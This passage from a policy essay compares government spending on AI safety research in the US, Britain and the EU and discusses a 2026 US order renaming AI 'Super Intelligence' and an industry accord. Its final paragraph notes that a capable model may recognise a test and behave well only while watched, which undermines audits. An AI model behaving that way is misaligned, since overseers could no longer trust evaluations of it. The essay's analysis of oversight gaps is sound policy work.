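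| What is counted | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, 2023 | $10.9 million | About $1.8 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2023 | 0.6% |
| The same, if donors paid half | About $5.5 million | The same | 0.3% |
| Institute for trustworthy AI in law and society | $20 million | About $500 million for 25 institutes | 4% |

The first two figures compare multi-year grants with a single year's spending, which overstates safety's share. They also omit safety projects that NSF funded through its general programmes, which understates it. The third figure includes an institute that works mainly on public participation and trust. Including DARPA would raise the share considerably if reliability counts as safety, but hardly at all if only loss of control does. As a rough check, the Georgetown group behind AGORA estimated that about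 2 percent of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, broadly defined. The federal share for loss of control alone was almost certainly lower.

According to the National Science and Technology Council, the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The budget then grew by hundreds of millions of dollars while safety was an official priority, but the one programme NSF created specifically for safety needed private donors.

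### Strategies as visions

By 2022 dozens of countries had published AI strategies, and scholars had begun to study them as a genre. The most influential study was *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach. It draws on the sociology of expectations and examines the policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany closely for the story each government told and the picture of society behind it.

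Bareis and Katzenbach found that the four governments they studied gave much the same reasons why their leaders must act. The governments said that AI was inevitable and would disrupt everything, that other countries were racing ahead, and that their own nation had a proud scientific past. But the futures they described were very different and matched each country's politics and economy. France's slogan, for example, was "AI for Humanity", and Germany's was "AI made in Germany". Bareis and Katzenbach concluded that governments help to bring these futures about by spending heavily on them, and may lock themselves into them.

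The first finding is convincing and also applies to much older plans, since Japan's Fifth Generation project served the same purpose for DARPA in 1983. The conclusion about lock-in goes further than four sets of documents can support. Bareis and Katzenbach did not compare research budgets before and after each strategy, so they could not tell which governments changed course and which described existing spending in grander words.

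Treating progress as inevitable also affects what a strategy can include on safety. If a technology is coming regardless, a government can prepare for it or try to develop it first, and waiting for better safety methods looks like giving up. This may be partly why strategies present safety far more often as a condition of public trust, which helps adoption, than as a reason to slow down.

Other researchers have counted topics across larger samples. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and institutes, which he chose before language models became widely known. Most covered privacy, fairness and accountability, but the guidelines hardly touched on subjects such as the danger of a hostile general AI. In 2025 researchers at MIT's AI Risk Repository used language models to classify more than 900 documents in AGORA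 by the risks they covered, and found security and transparency among the best-covered subjects.

Such counts help spot gaps, but they record only mentions. AGORA's entry on the 2020 law, *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), lists nine risk factors and 13 governance strategies, although the law sets aside no fixed sum for safety research. According to the entry, the law applies mainly to the government rather than to companies. Coding budgets in the same way would be much more informative, but few governments publish the necessary figures.

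### Britain funds alignment and Europe regulates

Britain was early to include loss of control of AI in its national strategy. In September 2021 the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose aims differ from people's. The rest of the strategy was mostly about growth, skills and research, and the government attached no funding to the statement.

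In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI safety urgent, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its budget was about £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its American counterpart in fiscal 2024. Much of the British money pays for staff who test companies' models, often before release, by agreement with the companies.

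Britain also pays outside researchers. In July 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project with £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems to their intended aims. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon, Anthropic and several charities. By early 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and about 60 projects had been chosen. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Britain modelled partly on DARPA, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI. The programme's researchers want to describe the world mathematically, state what an AI system must not cause, and prove that the system's plans stay within those limits. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for the proof to mean much outside narrow settings such as an electricity grid.

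This is the strongest example of a national AI policy steering research towards safety. The money was mostly new, applicants had to address loss of control directly, and some of the funding went to mathematicians and economists who had not previously worked on AI safety. A drawback of the partnership with AI companies is that a firm helping to pay for research on its own products may prefer some questions to others. However, the British government still provides a large share of the money and runs the selection process.

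The European Union's first AI strategy, in 2018, focused on investment, jobs and ethics. Its research programmes now spend about €1 billion a year on AI, and one of the networks they fund works on secure and safe AI. The EU has had much more influence through law. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 companies that offer the largest general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act presumes that a model carries such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

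A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks that they must always examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but the Commission can fine companies that ignore the legal duties behind it. European policy thus requires companies to test for loss of control, but no European research programme of comparable importance funds the development of those tests.

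### "Super Intelligence" and the accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy papers as far as the law permits, but existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one. For the purposes of the order, Super Intelligence includes everything that the 2020 law defines as AI, even simple systems such as spam filters.

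The President renamed an entire field without changing its contents. The new name will make later research on funding harder. Wiley expects "super intelligence" to appear in calls for proposals, and the standards agency NIST has said it is updating its own communications. Anyone who searches federal grants for the term in 2027 will find a large increase that does not correspond to any new research.

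The name could cause more serious confusion. Since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, "superintelligence" has usually meant a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field, and the council used it that way in 2016 when discussing loss of control. If the word covers all software that makes predictions, officials will need another term for the systems that worry safety researchers.

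The order may yet have a legal effect. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, and puts the deadline at the end of November. Wiley points out that a new definition could affect the laws that authorise AI research at NSF and the Department of Energy. Congress could use the change to drop the phrase about human-defined objectives, or to separate ordinary software from very capable systems.

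On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI, and describes the commitments as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

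The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little harsh if the outside auditors turn out to be independent, but the companies choose and pay them.

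### Research budgets and rules for companies

For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget by more than half, to about $3.9 billion, while protecting much of its AI research. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the same year, a large part of it for developing and buying drones. The request was larger than NSF's whole budget and over a thousand times the value of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards.

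The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is the closest current equivalent to the earlier augmentation plans. Officials want to use AI systems, supercomputers and automated laboratories to double the productivity of American science within ten years, and the department announced more than $320 million in early investments. The mission is a roadmap in the strict sense because it has a target capability, a deadline and funding. It treats safety mainly as the security of data and models. It focuses on augmenting the country's scientific output more than individual scientists.

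In the United States, policy now addresses safety more through companies' promises than through research plans, for good reasons. In 2016 the council expected industry's investment in AI to grow and wanted federal money to go where companies were unlikely to spend. Companies have since built all the leading models, and an accord or a law can oblige them to test a model before release, which a grant to a university cannot do.

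A rule about loss of control depends on research that the rule does not fund. Financial auditors have long-established methods for deciding whether a company's accounts are accurate. The new AI auditors can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its models and reported the results to its board, but they have no reliable way to establish that a model has no unintended aims, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Self-monitoring and confinement, two of the subjects in the 2016 plan, bear directly on that problem, but the federal government has given them very little dedicated funding in the decade since.
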